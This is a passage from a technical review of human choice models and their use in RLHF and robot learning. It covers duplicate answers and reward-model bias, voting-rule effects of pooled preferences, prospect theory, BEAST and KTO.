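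*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents all three effects by letting an option's score depend on which other options are present. The score is the sum of a base score, a term for each other option, a term for each pair of other options, and so on. In the attraction example, the decoy adds ln(60/40), or 0.41, to B's score relative to A's. With every term included, the formula can fit any choice probabilities, so it makes testable predictions only if the modeller leaves some terms out.

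Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect in 1982. Their participants chose among cars, restaurants, beers and other products, each described by two attributes. Adding a dominated option made participants more likely to choose the option that dominated it. Many later studies found the same effect with similar materials. But Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) that the effect typically disappeared when participants could see or taste even one of the attributes instead of reading a number for it. In the same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported 91 attempts to produce the effect, and only a small minority succeeded.

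Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the attraction effect requires people to be close to indifferent between the two main options and to notice that one of them dominates the decoy. That is a reasonable defence of the effect's existence, but it means the effect may be rare outside the laboratory. *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*, a 2021 paper by Jennifer Trendl, Neil Stewart and Timothy Mullett, found no attraction effect in choices between real films. The compromise effect has held up better. A 2016 meta-analysis by Nico Neumann, Ulf Böckenholt and Ashish Sinha found it on average, though results varied considerably between studies.

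An annotator's task of reading several answers to a question is more like choosing a film than reading a table of prices and battery lives, so the attraction effect is a weak reason to distrust reward models. Duplicate options are a much stronger reason, because they violate IIA even if people are perfectly consistent.

### Duplicate answers in RLHF

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three one-word guesses at a person's favourite pet, "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" each get 50% when they are the only options. Adding "feline" should split the cat lovers and leave "dog" at 50%. But the Boltzmann model learns equal scores for all three, so it predicts a third each. Such near-duplicates are common in language because the same answer can be worded in many ways.

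The same error can make a reward model favour the less popular kind of answer. Suppose 60% of annotators like detailed answers and 40% like brief ones, and each annotator picks a favourite from two detailed answers and one brief one. Those who like detail split their votes between two answers, so the detailed answers get 30% each and the brief one gets 40%. A Boltzmann model fitted to these choices scores the brief answer ln(40/30), or 0.29, above either detailed one. A language model trained on that score learns to give brief answers, though most annotators prefer detailed ones. If annotators had compared one detailed answer with one brief one, the detailed answer would have scored ln(60/40), or 0.41, higher.

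Xu and colleagues work out when the reversal happens. Let q be the share of the popular kind among the answers that a language model generates for annotators, and k the number of answers shown at once. If the reward model gives all answers of one kind the same score, it puts the popular kind first only when that kind's support among annotators exceeds

(q − qᵏ) / (1 − qᵏ − (1 − q)ᵏ)

With k = 2 the threshold is 50% whatever q is, so the majority always wins. If 80% of the generated answers are popular, the threshold rises to 60% for three answers and 66% for four, and approaches 80% for long lists. A language model that already produces mostly popular answers therefore makes the problem worse.

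Xu and colleagues tested whether this happens in a trained network, using answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5's answers tended to be concise and GPT-4's more informative. GPT-4 also took the place of human annotators, with prompts that asked it to choose a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs of answers predicted about 70% of the test choices correctly. One trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers did worse than guessing. Because the annotators were simulated, the experiment tests the mathematics in a real network but not how people choose.

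The problem does not show up in standard training, which uses pairs, because a pair has no third option to divide the vote. Having annotators rank several answers and then splitting each ranking into pairs also avoids the problem in this example, since 60% of the rankings put each detailed answer above the brief one.

Comparing answers in pairs does not avoid this problem in every method, though. In some less common methods, such as inclusive learning, the probability that the language model gives to an answer is also its score. Suppose the more popular of two ideas can be worded in 10 ways and the other in 100, and the comparisons set the odds between any wording of the first and any wording of the second at 3 to 2. The total weights are then 30 to 200, so the language model expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues suggest that this would favour long answers,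 because a longer message can be worded in more ways.

### Similar paths for robots

Duplicates are an even more common problem in learning from demonstrations, where the options are all the paths a person could have taken and most paths have many near-copies. Suppose there is one way to pass an obstacle on the left and nine nearly identical ways to pass it on the right, all equally good. The Boltzmann model predicts that people will go left 10% of the time. A robot using this model will treat going left as an unlikely choice, and when it sees someone do so, it may infer that the person dislikes something on the right.

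Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed a correction called LESS, short for "limiting errors due to similar selections", in *LESS is More* (2020). It divides each path's weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(path) ∝ exp(β × r(path)) / (total similarity of the path to all available paths)

A path's similarity to itself is 1, and its similarity to a very different path is close to 0. In the example, each path on the right has a total similarity of about 9, so the nine together count as much as the one on the left, and the predicted chance of choosing the left path becomes 50%.

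In a user study, Bobu and colleagues found that LESS explained people's choices of path better than the Boltzmann model did. LESS also inferred rewards more accurately in small simulated worlds where the researchers knew the true rewards. They then applied it to demonstrations that people gave to a seven-joint robot arm. The correction depends on the designer's measure of similarity. If the designer groups two paths that people see as quite different, LESS will underestimate how often they take each one.

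### What pooling does to a score

In the earlier example, three people with different rankings were each consistent, but their majority preferences formed a cycle, which social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle. Suppose Ana ranks the answers A, B, C; Bob ranks them B, C, A; and Carla ranks them C, A, B. A reward model fitted to their votes gives all three answers the same score and so predicts a 50% split on every pair, although the actual split is 67 to 33.

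*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a crowd's majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle, and that cycles arise under mild conditions. According to *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, even with only three annotators. However, the proofs assume that people's rankings are partly random, and real tastes may be more orderly. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) examined how a selected group from a larger survey ranked ten kinds of sushi. None of the 120 triples formed a majority cycle, but only 69% satisfied strong transitivity. The crowd, like individuals, had a clear order of preference but no fixed strengths of preference.

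Even without a cycle, the pooled scores may not put the majority's favourite first. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of annotators who prefer each answer to each of the others, and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores if annotators compare all three pairs equally often.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Fitted score |
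|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

Most annotators put A first, but the reward model scores B highest. It predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, but B actually wins 40% of the time. This happens because the training loss is lowest when each answer's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its observed ones. An answer's predicted total rises with its score, so the scores rank the answers by their average observed win rates. The Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it, produces the same order.

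Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell derived this result in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't among the reward model's inputs. This includes the annotator's identity, and also the instructions when some annotators judge how helpful an answer is and others judge how harmless it is. The pooled score then trades off helpfulness and harmlessness according to the Borda count, although no one chose that rule. They proposed learning a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number, so that a wide spread would be a sign of hidden context.

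Removing C from the data would put A ahead of B again, by 0.41. An irrelevant option can therefore change the scores of the other two even when annotators only compare pairs. Pukdee and colleagues show that training weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so A would also come first if annotators compared A with B much more often than the other pairs.

The Borda count also ignores how much people care. Averaging everyone's reward functions would account for this, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that the average can't be recovered from comparisons alone if they don't record who made them. From such data, no estimator of the usual kind can even recover how much the reward gap between two answers varies from person to person.

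### What disagreement can mean

Annotators often disagree. *ELSPR* (2025) cites agreement rates as low as 65.7%, and OpenAI reported in 2022 that the annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The disagreement could come from random errors or from stable differences between people.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third possibility, that some annotators have no preference and answer only because they are required to. They find that if these annotators pick at random, a single forced choice per annotator shows only the overall split. For instance, a 70% share for A could arise if 40% prefer A and the other 60% have no preference, with half of them picking A.

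The remedy is to change what annotators are asked. Letting them abstain shows what share have no preference. Asking the same people twice makes it possible to measure lasting disagreement, which is how much more often two different people disagree than one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. Saravanan and colleagues prove that both changes are necessary to distinguish random error, lasting disagreement and lack of preference, although they tested their estimators only on synthetic data. A developer should average out random errors, might offer different answers to people with lasting differences, and should ask a better question if most annotators have no preference.

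Grouping annotators by what they want is harder still. Suppose half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it also would if half ranked them B, C, A and half A, C, B. A developer who could offer two answers should offer A and C in the first case, and A and B in the second. Anonymous pairwise labels are identical in the two cases, but full rankings would tell them apart. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues with the general argument for collecting feedback richer than pairs.

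### Models without a single score

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the score with a list of numbers. In the simplest version of their general preference model, each answer i has two numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, and the log-odds that annotators prefer answer 1 to answer 2 are

a₁ × b₂ − b₁ × a₂

If b is the same for every answer, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model with a as the score. If the pairs of numbers for three answers are arrows of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart, the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each about 70% of the time. The model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences if each answer's list of numbers is long enough, and it needs to process each answer only once, as an ordinary reward model does.

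Zhang and colleagues tested the general model on circular preferences that they constructed from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI ratings. One circle put honesty above truthfulness, truthfulness above helpfulness, and helpfulness above honesty. The general model predicted every choice correctly, while Bradley-Terry reward models predicted between 50% and 63% correctly. Giving each option a single score can match at most two of the three preferences in such a circle, so 63% is close to the best these models can do, although Zhang and colleagues liken their results to random guessing. The test shows that the general model can learn circular preferences, but it doesn't show that people have them.

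On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the general model raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. Most RewardBench prompts have only one good answer and one bad one, and a circular preference needs at least three answers, so the gains probably come from the model's extra flexibility. The effects on trained language models were mixed. In the final round of one comparison, training with the general model raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 42.1% to 45.6%, but the answers also grew longer, and the length-corrected win rate fell from 40.0% to 36.1%.

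Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that, for any fixed list length, some circles leave no room in this design for another answer that beats every member. They therefore add an ordinary score to the circular part, so that one answer can be clearly best while the others form a circle. With a small base model, this improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 1.2 percentage points.

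If preferences can be circular, there may be no highest-scoring answer, and training needs another goal. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Rémi Munos and colleagues treat training as a game between two language models, each rewarded for producing the answer that people prefer. The goal is a model that no rival would beat more than half the time. For Ana, Bob and Carla, the solution is to give each of the three answers a third of the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses voting theory to argue for the same kind of solution, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery.

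Dropping the score leaves open whose preferences should count. In the earlier example with a 60–40 split, Nash learning would always give answer A, because a majority prefers it to each of the other two, although 40% of people rank it last. The Borda count gives B, which no one ranks last. Many people would consider B the better compromise, so the supposedly faulty reward model has some merit in this case.

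### Does RLHF pass the voting tests after all?

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well if it breaks basic rules such as choosing the Condorcet winner, the answer that beats every other in a majority vote. They answer that each pair of answers usually gets only one label. The observed win rate for a pair is then 0% or 100%, and an answer's average win rate depends only on how many rivals it beats. Ranking answers by the number of rivals they beat is called Copeland's rule, and it always puts a Condorcet winner first. If several people label the same pair, developers can get the same guarantee by replacing their labels with the majority's choice. In the 60–40 example, A would then beat two rivals, B one and C none, and the reward model would put A first.

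With one label per pair, however, the guarantee applies to the labels, not the population. Suppose a different annotator, drawn at random from the 60–40 population, labels each of the three pairs. A beats both rivals with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. B beats both with probability 40%, because everyone prefers it to C. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle. The population's Condorcet winner, A, is therefore less likely to come first than B.

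A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If thousands of prompts pose the same kind of choice, and the network treats them alike, their single labels act like repeated votes on one question. The win rates move back towards 60% and 40%, and the Borda ranking returns. Developers who want Copeland's rule would have to pay several annotators to label each comparison, then take the majority vote before training. Xiao and colleagues also show that RLHF fails another condition they propose, that a language model's mix of answers should represent different groups of people fairly.

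## How well do theories of risky choice predict what people do?

People often choose between options with uncertain outcomes, such as routes to work or medical treatments. The Boltzmann model usually scores each option by its expected reward, the average of its possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. Psychologists and economists have tested this assumption mostly on gambles for money, which they have also used in the largest comparisons of rival theories.

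### Expected utility and prospect theory

The simplest theory of gambling is that people choose the gamble with the highest average payout. Expected utility theory replaces each payoff x with its utility u(x), a measure of how much the money is worth to the person:

Value of a gamble = Σ p(i) × u(x(i))

Utility usually rises more slowly as people get richer, which makes large risks unattractive. But in the standard version, utility depends on a person's total wealth, which a small bet hardly changes. Someone with $50,000 and logarithmic utility should accept a coin flip that could lose them $100 if it could also win them at least about $100.20.

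Most people want much more than that. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to account for this and other departures from expected utility, and revised it in 1992. In their theory, people see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they have now. Sensitivity falls with distance from that point, so going from $0 to $100 matters more than going from $1,000 to $1,100. This curvature makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble to avoid a loss. People are also loss-averse, meaning that a loss affects them more than a gain of the same size. With the median values from the 1992 experiments, the value function is

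v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

An even chance of losing $100 is then acceptable only if the possible gain g satisfies g^0.88 ≥ 2.25 × 100^0.88, so g must be at least $251.

That calculation leaves out the theory's other component, probability weighting. People act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. The 1992 formula for the weight of a probability p is

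w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with a median γ of 0.61 for gains. A 1% chance of winning then counts as 5.5%, and a 99% chance counts as 91%. This would explain why people buy lottery tickets and why they pay extra to turn a near-certainty into a certainty. When a gamble has several prizes, the formula applies to the chance of winning at least a given amount, which shifts weight from middling prizes to extreme ones.

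Neither theory includes random error, so researchers usually put the value of each gamble into the Boltzmann formula in place of the reward. Comparing the theories then tests what belongs inside the exponential. A system that wrongly puts expected reward there will misinterpret people's choices. For example, if someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200, the system will infer that losing $100 matters more to them than winning $200, when part of the reason for refusing may be how they weigh probabilities.

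### Nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) compared theories on 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. The choices come from the choices13k dataset, collected on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants saw the prizes and probabilities of two gambles, chose one, and received a bonus based on one of their choices, picked at random.

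The researchers trained a neural network to find the best formula for u instead of picking one themselves. The network could give any payoff any utility, but it had to multiply each utility by the stated probability and add the results. Its errors are therefore evidence against expected utility theory itself rather than against a poor choice of formula. The researchers then removed the constraints in steps and tested each version on about 1,000 pairs not used to train it. The table shows how often each version gave a probability above 50% to the gamble that most participants chose.

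| Theory | What it allows | Majority choice predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any value for each payoff | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | Also any weight for each probability | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Two value functions and two weighting functions, mixed to suit the pair | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | Any function of both gambles | 84.8% |

Expected utility and prospect theory score much closer together here than in the Zurich study of cash values, where they were 11% and 95% complete. The main reason is the choice of baseline, since the Zurich study's naive rule already predicts fairly well. Measured against a coin toss, expected utility achieves 90% of the unconstrained network's improvement and prospect theory 93%. Most choices between these gambles are easy to predict, and the theories differ on the rest.

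Predictions improved most when models dropped the assumption that a gamble's value is independent of the gamble it is compared with. Letting the value of a payoff depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble barely improved predictions, but letting it also depend on the payoffs in the rival gamble improved them markedly. Like the attraction and compromise effects, this is evidence against giving each option a single score. The data are choice rates averaged over many people with different tastes, which could produce the same pattern, but Peterson and colleagues report similar results when they evaluated the models on individual participants.

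The unconstrained network predicts well but explains little, so the researchers built the mixture of theories to imitate it with familiar parts. One of its value functions treats gains and losses alike, and the other is loss-averse. One of its weighting functions leaves probabilities unchanged, and the other exaggerates low ones. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set how the functions are blended. The largest payoff, the smallest payoff and the spread of payoffs best predicted which value function the model used. Loss aversion therefore appears in some choices but not others, so no single λ (the 2.25 in the value function) describes all of them.

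### How much of the pattern is noise?

In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024), Thomas, Straub and colleagues tested whether models trained on choices13k, which was collected online, could predict choices made in the laboratory. The laboratory data came from a 2015 competition in which students in Israel chose between similar gambles. Models trained on either dataset predicted the other less accurately. A network trained on the students' choices had a mean squared error of 0.0053 on new laboratory problems and 0.0277 on the online data. A network trained only on the online data had an error of 0.0130 on new online problems and 0.0194 on the laboratory ones.

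The two groups differed most when one gamble dominated the other, meaning that it gave at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for at least one amount. For 95% of such pairs, between 84% and 100% of the students chose the dominant gamble, compared with 62% to 97% of the online participants.

Thomas and colleagues tested whether the online workers were simply less careful than the students. They added two sources of noise, fitted to the online data, to the network trained on the students. In the fitted model, 27.6% of online workers guess, and for the rest the log-odds of choosing a gamble are 0.62 times those of the students. If 95% of students choose the better gamble, the model predicts that 76% of online workers will. The added noise cut the network's error on the online data by almost half, closing more than half of the gap in error between this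 network and those trained on the online data.

Multiplying the log-odds by 0.62 has the same effect as multiplying β by 0.62, so the Boltzmann model can account for that part of the noise with a lower β, but it cannot account for the guessing. If 27.6% of people guess, at most about 86% will choose the better option, however much better it is, while the Boltzmann model predicts that the share will approach 100% as the difference between the options grows. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to such choices could never learn a gap of more than about 1.8 between two scores.

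The critique matters less for the accuracy figures in the table, since noise of this kind pulls choice rates towards 50% without moving any of them across it. It matters more for how the mixture of theories handles dominated gambles, which make up 16% of choices13k. For these, the model bypasses its value functions and predicts a fixed probability learned from the online workers, and Thomas and colleagues show that this probability would be wrong for the students. However, the laboratory is not clearly the better guide to behaviour in general. Thomas and colleagues cite one study in which online workers did better than laboratory participants on a check of whether they were following instructions. Payment also differed, with the students earning an average of 45 shekels, including a show-up fee, and the online workers $0.75 plus a small bonus.

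### Prediction competitions and BEAST

The 2015 dataset comes from a competition in which researchers submitted models to predict choices the organisers had not yet published. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a second competition, held in 2018, with 210 problems for training and 60 for testing. Participants in the experiments chose between the same two gambles 25 times and, after the first five choices, saw what each gamble would have paid.

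BEAST ("best estimate and sampling tools") did best in 2015 and inspired the leading entries in 2018. It assumes that a person adds together three things: the difference between the gambles' expected values, the difference between their average outcomes in a few mental simulations, and random noise. The simulations use four "tools". One draws outcomes with their true probabilities, one treats all outcomes as equally likely, one assumes the worst outcome, and one depends mainly on whether an outcome is a gain or a loss. BEAST has no probability weighting function.

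If someone chooses between $3 for certain and an 80% chance of $4, the expected values are $3.00 and $3.20, which favours the gamble by $0.20. If they imagine one outcome of each option and assume the worst, they compare $3 with $0, which favours the certain payment by $3.00, and they take it. If they instead draw an outcome with its true probability, they will usually imagine winning the $4 and choose the gamble. Much of the randomness in BEAST comes from these simulations, so how often people err depends on the possible payoffs in each gamble as well as the gap in expected value, whereas in the Boltzmann model it depends only on the gap.

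The organisers scored the models by mean squared error, which they also converted into an equivalent number of observations. This is the number of people whose choices a researcher would have to average to predict the next person's choice as well as the model does. The winning entry scored 23.7. It used gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, and took BEAST's predictions and psychological ingredients as inputs. An entry based heavily on BEAST, without machine learning, came second with 22.7. The only entry without behavioural theory came 16th out of 20, with 15.2.

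Plonsky and colleagues also compared BEAST with prospect theory on the choices people made before seeing any results, the setting prospect theory was designed for. BEAST scored 15.2 and prospect theory 7.2. A version of prospect theory in which everyone always takes the higher-valued gamble scored 0.97, so it was about as informative as watching a single person would have been. Allowing for errors in choice improved prospect theory's predictions more than switching to BEAST did. The comparison slightly favours BEAST because the researchers fitted it to a larger share of the training data.

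In *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations*, Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026) attribute BEAST's success to its assumptions about how people choose. In prospect theory, people believe the stated probabilities and evaluate each gamble separately, whereas in BEAST they behave as if they doubt the description, recall similar situations, and choose what worked best in them. Ido Erev helped develop BEAST and organise both competitions, so the problems may suit its assumptions, although the organisers tested every model on new choices.

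*Beyond analytic bounds* describes a test of 58 published models in which the 1992 version of cumulative prospect theory best predicted individuals' choices, both for gambles with only gains and for those that mixed gains and losses. The main part of the 2018 competition instead required predictions of a group's average choice rate. Models that average over many simulated people, as BEAST does, have an advantage at that task, but a value-learning system that serves one person needs to predict that individual's choices.

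### Combining theory with data

*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) presents the fullest version of the winning 2018 model, BEAST-GB. On two large datasets, the model predicted choices more accurately than neural networks and dozens of behavioural models. It also predicted choices well in experimental settings it was not trained on, which matters more for value learning than accuracy on familiar gambles.

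In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues generated about 100,000 pairs of gambles, labelled them with BEAST's predictions, and trained a neural network to reproduce those labels. They then trained the network further on people's actual choices. On the 2015 competition's test problems, this network had a mean squared error of 0.0053, compared with 0.0099 for BEAST alone and 0.0739 for a network trained only on the raw human data.

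Pretraining helped more when there was less human data. With 1% of the choices13k training set, or about 100 problems, the pretrained network had an error of 0.016, compared with 0.039 for a network without pretraining. With the whole training set of about 10,000 problems, the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947. By then, the network without pretraining could learn from the data the regularities that the theory had supplied to the other.

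Theory may also help less when people read about their options in ordinary language. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) built BEAST into several models, in one case by pretraining on 20,000 numerical problems that BEAST had labelled. GPT-4o fine-tuned on human choices predicted people's choices better than the models that included behavioural theory.

### Prospect theory's effects do replicate

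Kahneman and Tversky's original findings have mostly replicated, even though models based on prospect theory did not come near the top of the 2015 competition. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put the 1979 questions, with adjusted currencies, to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Twelve of the 13 contrasts that the theory predicts appeared again in the pooled data, although many were weaker than in the original. Erev and colleagues point out that the 2015 competition's training data also reproduced the main effects, including loss aversion and the overweighting of rare events.

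These results are compatible because replications and competitions test different things. A researcher replicating an effect picks a pair of questions for which the theory predicts a reversal and checks whether most people's answers reverse. To do well in a competition, a model has to predict how many people will choose each gamble across a wide range of problems, most of them not designed to show a particular effect.

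Loss aversion has also held up on average. Alexander Brown, Taisuke Imai, Ferdinand Vieider and Colin Camerer combined 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.96, with a 95% interval for the mean of 1.82 to 2.10. This is a little below the 1992 estimate of 2.25. With the curvature unchanged, a person would need a possible gain of about $214, instead of $251, to accept an even chance of losing $100. Individual estimates vary widely, so 1.96 would be a poor guess for any one person.

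### What KTO takes from prospect theory

Some methods for training language models borrow from prospect theory directly. The best known is Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*. It learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable. The outcome r is the same log-ratio that DPO uses, which measures how much more probable training has made the answer. The reference point z₀ is the average outcome over the answers that the model currently gives. For each answer, the loss is

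Desirable: λ_D × [1 − σ(β × (r − z₀))]

Undesirable: λ_U × [1 − σ(β × (z₀ − r))]

Training therefore makes desirable answers more likely than the reference point and undesirable ones less likely. In this formula, β sets how quickly the curve flattens, and the two λs set how much each label counts.

KTO's value function differs from the one Kahneman and Tversky fitted to people's choices. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with a logistic one because the exponent made training unstable. The table compares the 1992 value function with KTO's at β = 0.1 and equal λs, both scaled so that a gain of 10 has a value of 1.

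| Distance from the reference point | People, 1992 medians | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −17.1 | −2.2 |
| −10 | −2.25 | −1 |
| +10 | 1 | 1 |
| +100 | 7.6 | 2.2 |

The human value function keeps growing as outcomes get larger, while KTO's levels off. KTO also has no loss aversion by default, because λ_D and λ_U are both 1. When the numbers of desirable and undesirable answers differ, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the desirable ones between 1 and 1.5 times as much total weight as the undesirable ones, the opposite of loss aversion. The λs depend on an answer's label rather than on which side of the reference point it falls. The outcome in KTO is how much more probable training has made an answer, which someone reading the answer can't see and so doesn't experience.

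KTO nonetheless performs well. A model trained with KTO on UltraFeedback scored 53.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 40.0% when trained with DPO. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the scores were 52.6% and 44.1%. These results are weak evidence about human psychology, because UltraFeedback's ratings come from an AI model and the test questions have right answers. When Ethayarajh and colleagues made undesirable answers count twice as much as desirable ones, which is close to the loss aversion found in people, KTO's scores fell to 47.0% on GSM8K and 30.5% on BIG-Bench Hard.

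A better explanation, which the paper offers in part, is that KTO tolerates bad labels. The logistic curve is steepest at the reference point and nearly flat far from it. At β = 0.1, an answer 50 units from the reference point influences training about 3% as much as one at the reference point. If an annotator mislabels a terrible answer as desirable, that answer has little effect on training. DPO takes the logarithm of the logistic function, so the pairs the model gets most wrong have the most influence. When Ethayarajh and colleagues used that logarithm in KTO, the mathematics score fell by 11 points and the reasoning score by 9.4.

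The KTO paper also argues that training methods work partly because they reflect human biases. It proves that DPO and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, belong to a family it calls human-aware losses, and finds that these two beat two methods outside the family. But membership requires only a reference point and a value function that never decreases, not loss aversion or curvature. Four methods are also too few to show which shared feature helped. The paper reports a larger lead for KTO over DPO with human judges than with AI judges, which is evidence that people liked the answers but doesn't show why the method produced them.

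Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value function for monetary gambles almost certainly doesn't match how people judge text. Researchers could test this directly by asking readers what quality they expect, showing them better and worse answers, and measuring whether disappointment outweighs pleasant surprise. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) later applied the formula to image generators without such a test, again using the logistic function as a stand-in for human utility.

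### Humanline and perceived probability

KTO leaves out probability weighting, on the grounds that people do not see the probabilities of a language model's possible answers. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) put it back to explain why training on answers the model has just produced usually works better than training on a fixed collection from other sources. They propose that people judge a model by their impression of what it is likely to produce, and that fresh answers match this impression more closely. The match is imperfect because prospect theory implies that people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes.

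Liu and colleagues construct a way of sampling tokens (words or parts of words) that imitates probability weighting, and prove that clipping, a technique used in PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, is a limiting case of it. Both algorithms compare each token's probability under the current model with its probability under a slightly older one. If the ratio of the two has moved too far from 1, clipping limits how much that token can affect training, which engineers introduced to keep training stable.

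They then change DPO, KTO and GRPO by regularly updating the reference model to a recent version of the model in training and by clipping the token ratios, usually to between 0.22 and 4.48, before computing the loss. In instruction-following tests, training on fresh answers had given win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on a fixed collection. With the two changes, the fixed collection worked about as well as fresh answers, provided the starting model already gave its answers a reasonably high probability. In mathematics, GRPO with the changes reached 59.3% accuracy, the same as the standard method, even when it collected new answers 64 times less often.

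These engineering results are useful but are weak evidence about perception. Most of the improvement in following instructions came from updating the reference model, which is unrelated to probability weighting. The clipping range is the one that worked best in training and was not derived from human choices. An AI model judged the instruction-following answers, and a program can check the mathematics. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception may matter even in mathematics because the reasoning is in ordinary language. It seems more likely that the changes make training more stable whatever the task.

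The proof shows that two formulas coincide in a special case, but it cannot show that people perceive language models as the formula describes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the weighting found for money also applies to text. One reason to doubt this is that the 1992 participants read the probabilities, whereas people who use a chatbot learn what it tends to do by using it. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev found that people who learned about gambles by sampling them chose as if they gave rare outcomes too little weight.

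### Robots that allow for risk aversion

Roboticists have compared risk-aware models with people's behaviour more directly. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon et al., 2020) gives the example of a choice between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, but people tend to take the $100. With the 1992 values, the certain payment has a value of 57.5 and winning $130 has a value of 72.5. Multiplying 72.5 by the true probability of 80% gives the gamble a value of 58.0, slightly more than the certain payment. The 1992 formula gives 80% a weight of only 0.61, which reduces the gamble's value to 44.0, well below that of the certain payment.

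Kwon and colleagues gave robots a model of people based on cumulative prospect theory and compared it with the Boltzmann model. In one user study, people said whether they would stop or speed up at a traffic light about to turn red. In another, people stacked cups with a robot arm and could build either an efficient tower that might collapse or a stable but less efficient one. The prospect theory model predicted people's choices more accurately in both studies. It has more parameters than the Boltzmann model, which makes a close fit easier, but the robot that used it also worked with people more safely and efficiently.

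Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues (2017) built risk aversion into inverse reinforcement learning, so that the system infers a person's attitude to risk along with what they want. They used coherent risk measures instead of prospect theory. These are a family of formulas from finance that range from the average outcome to the worst possible outcome, and one of them is the average over the worst fifth of outcomes. Suppose one road takes 10 minutes nine times out of ten and 60 minutes otherwise, and another always takes 20. The first road averages 15 minutes overall but 35 minutes in the worst fifth of cases, so a cautious driver chooses the second. A system built on the assumption that people care only about the average would infer that this driver dislikes something about the first road.

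In a driving game, ten people followed a car that manoeuvred unpredictably. The risk-sensitive model matched their driving better than a risk-neutral one did, especially when a crash was possible, and it identified drivers who ranged from very cautious to nearly risk-neutral. The study shows that people's attitudes to risk differ, but ten drivers are too few to estimate how common each attitude is. The model also cannot represent someone who seeks risk, as prospect theory predicts people will when every option is a loss.

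## Are the preferences that annotators report stable?

The theories in the last section differ on how people weigh prizes and probabilities, but most of them assume that people have preferences before anyone asks about them. Survey researchers and psychologists have doubted this since the 1960s, and a few recent studies have looked for the same problem among the annotators whose judgments are used to train AI systems.

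### Answers without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse studied a panel of Americans who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question asked whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. People's answers correlated only weakly from one interview to the next, and about as strongly over four years as over two. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the four-year correlation would have been lower. Converse concluded in 1964 that a minority held firm opinions on this question and the rest answered more or less at random.

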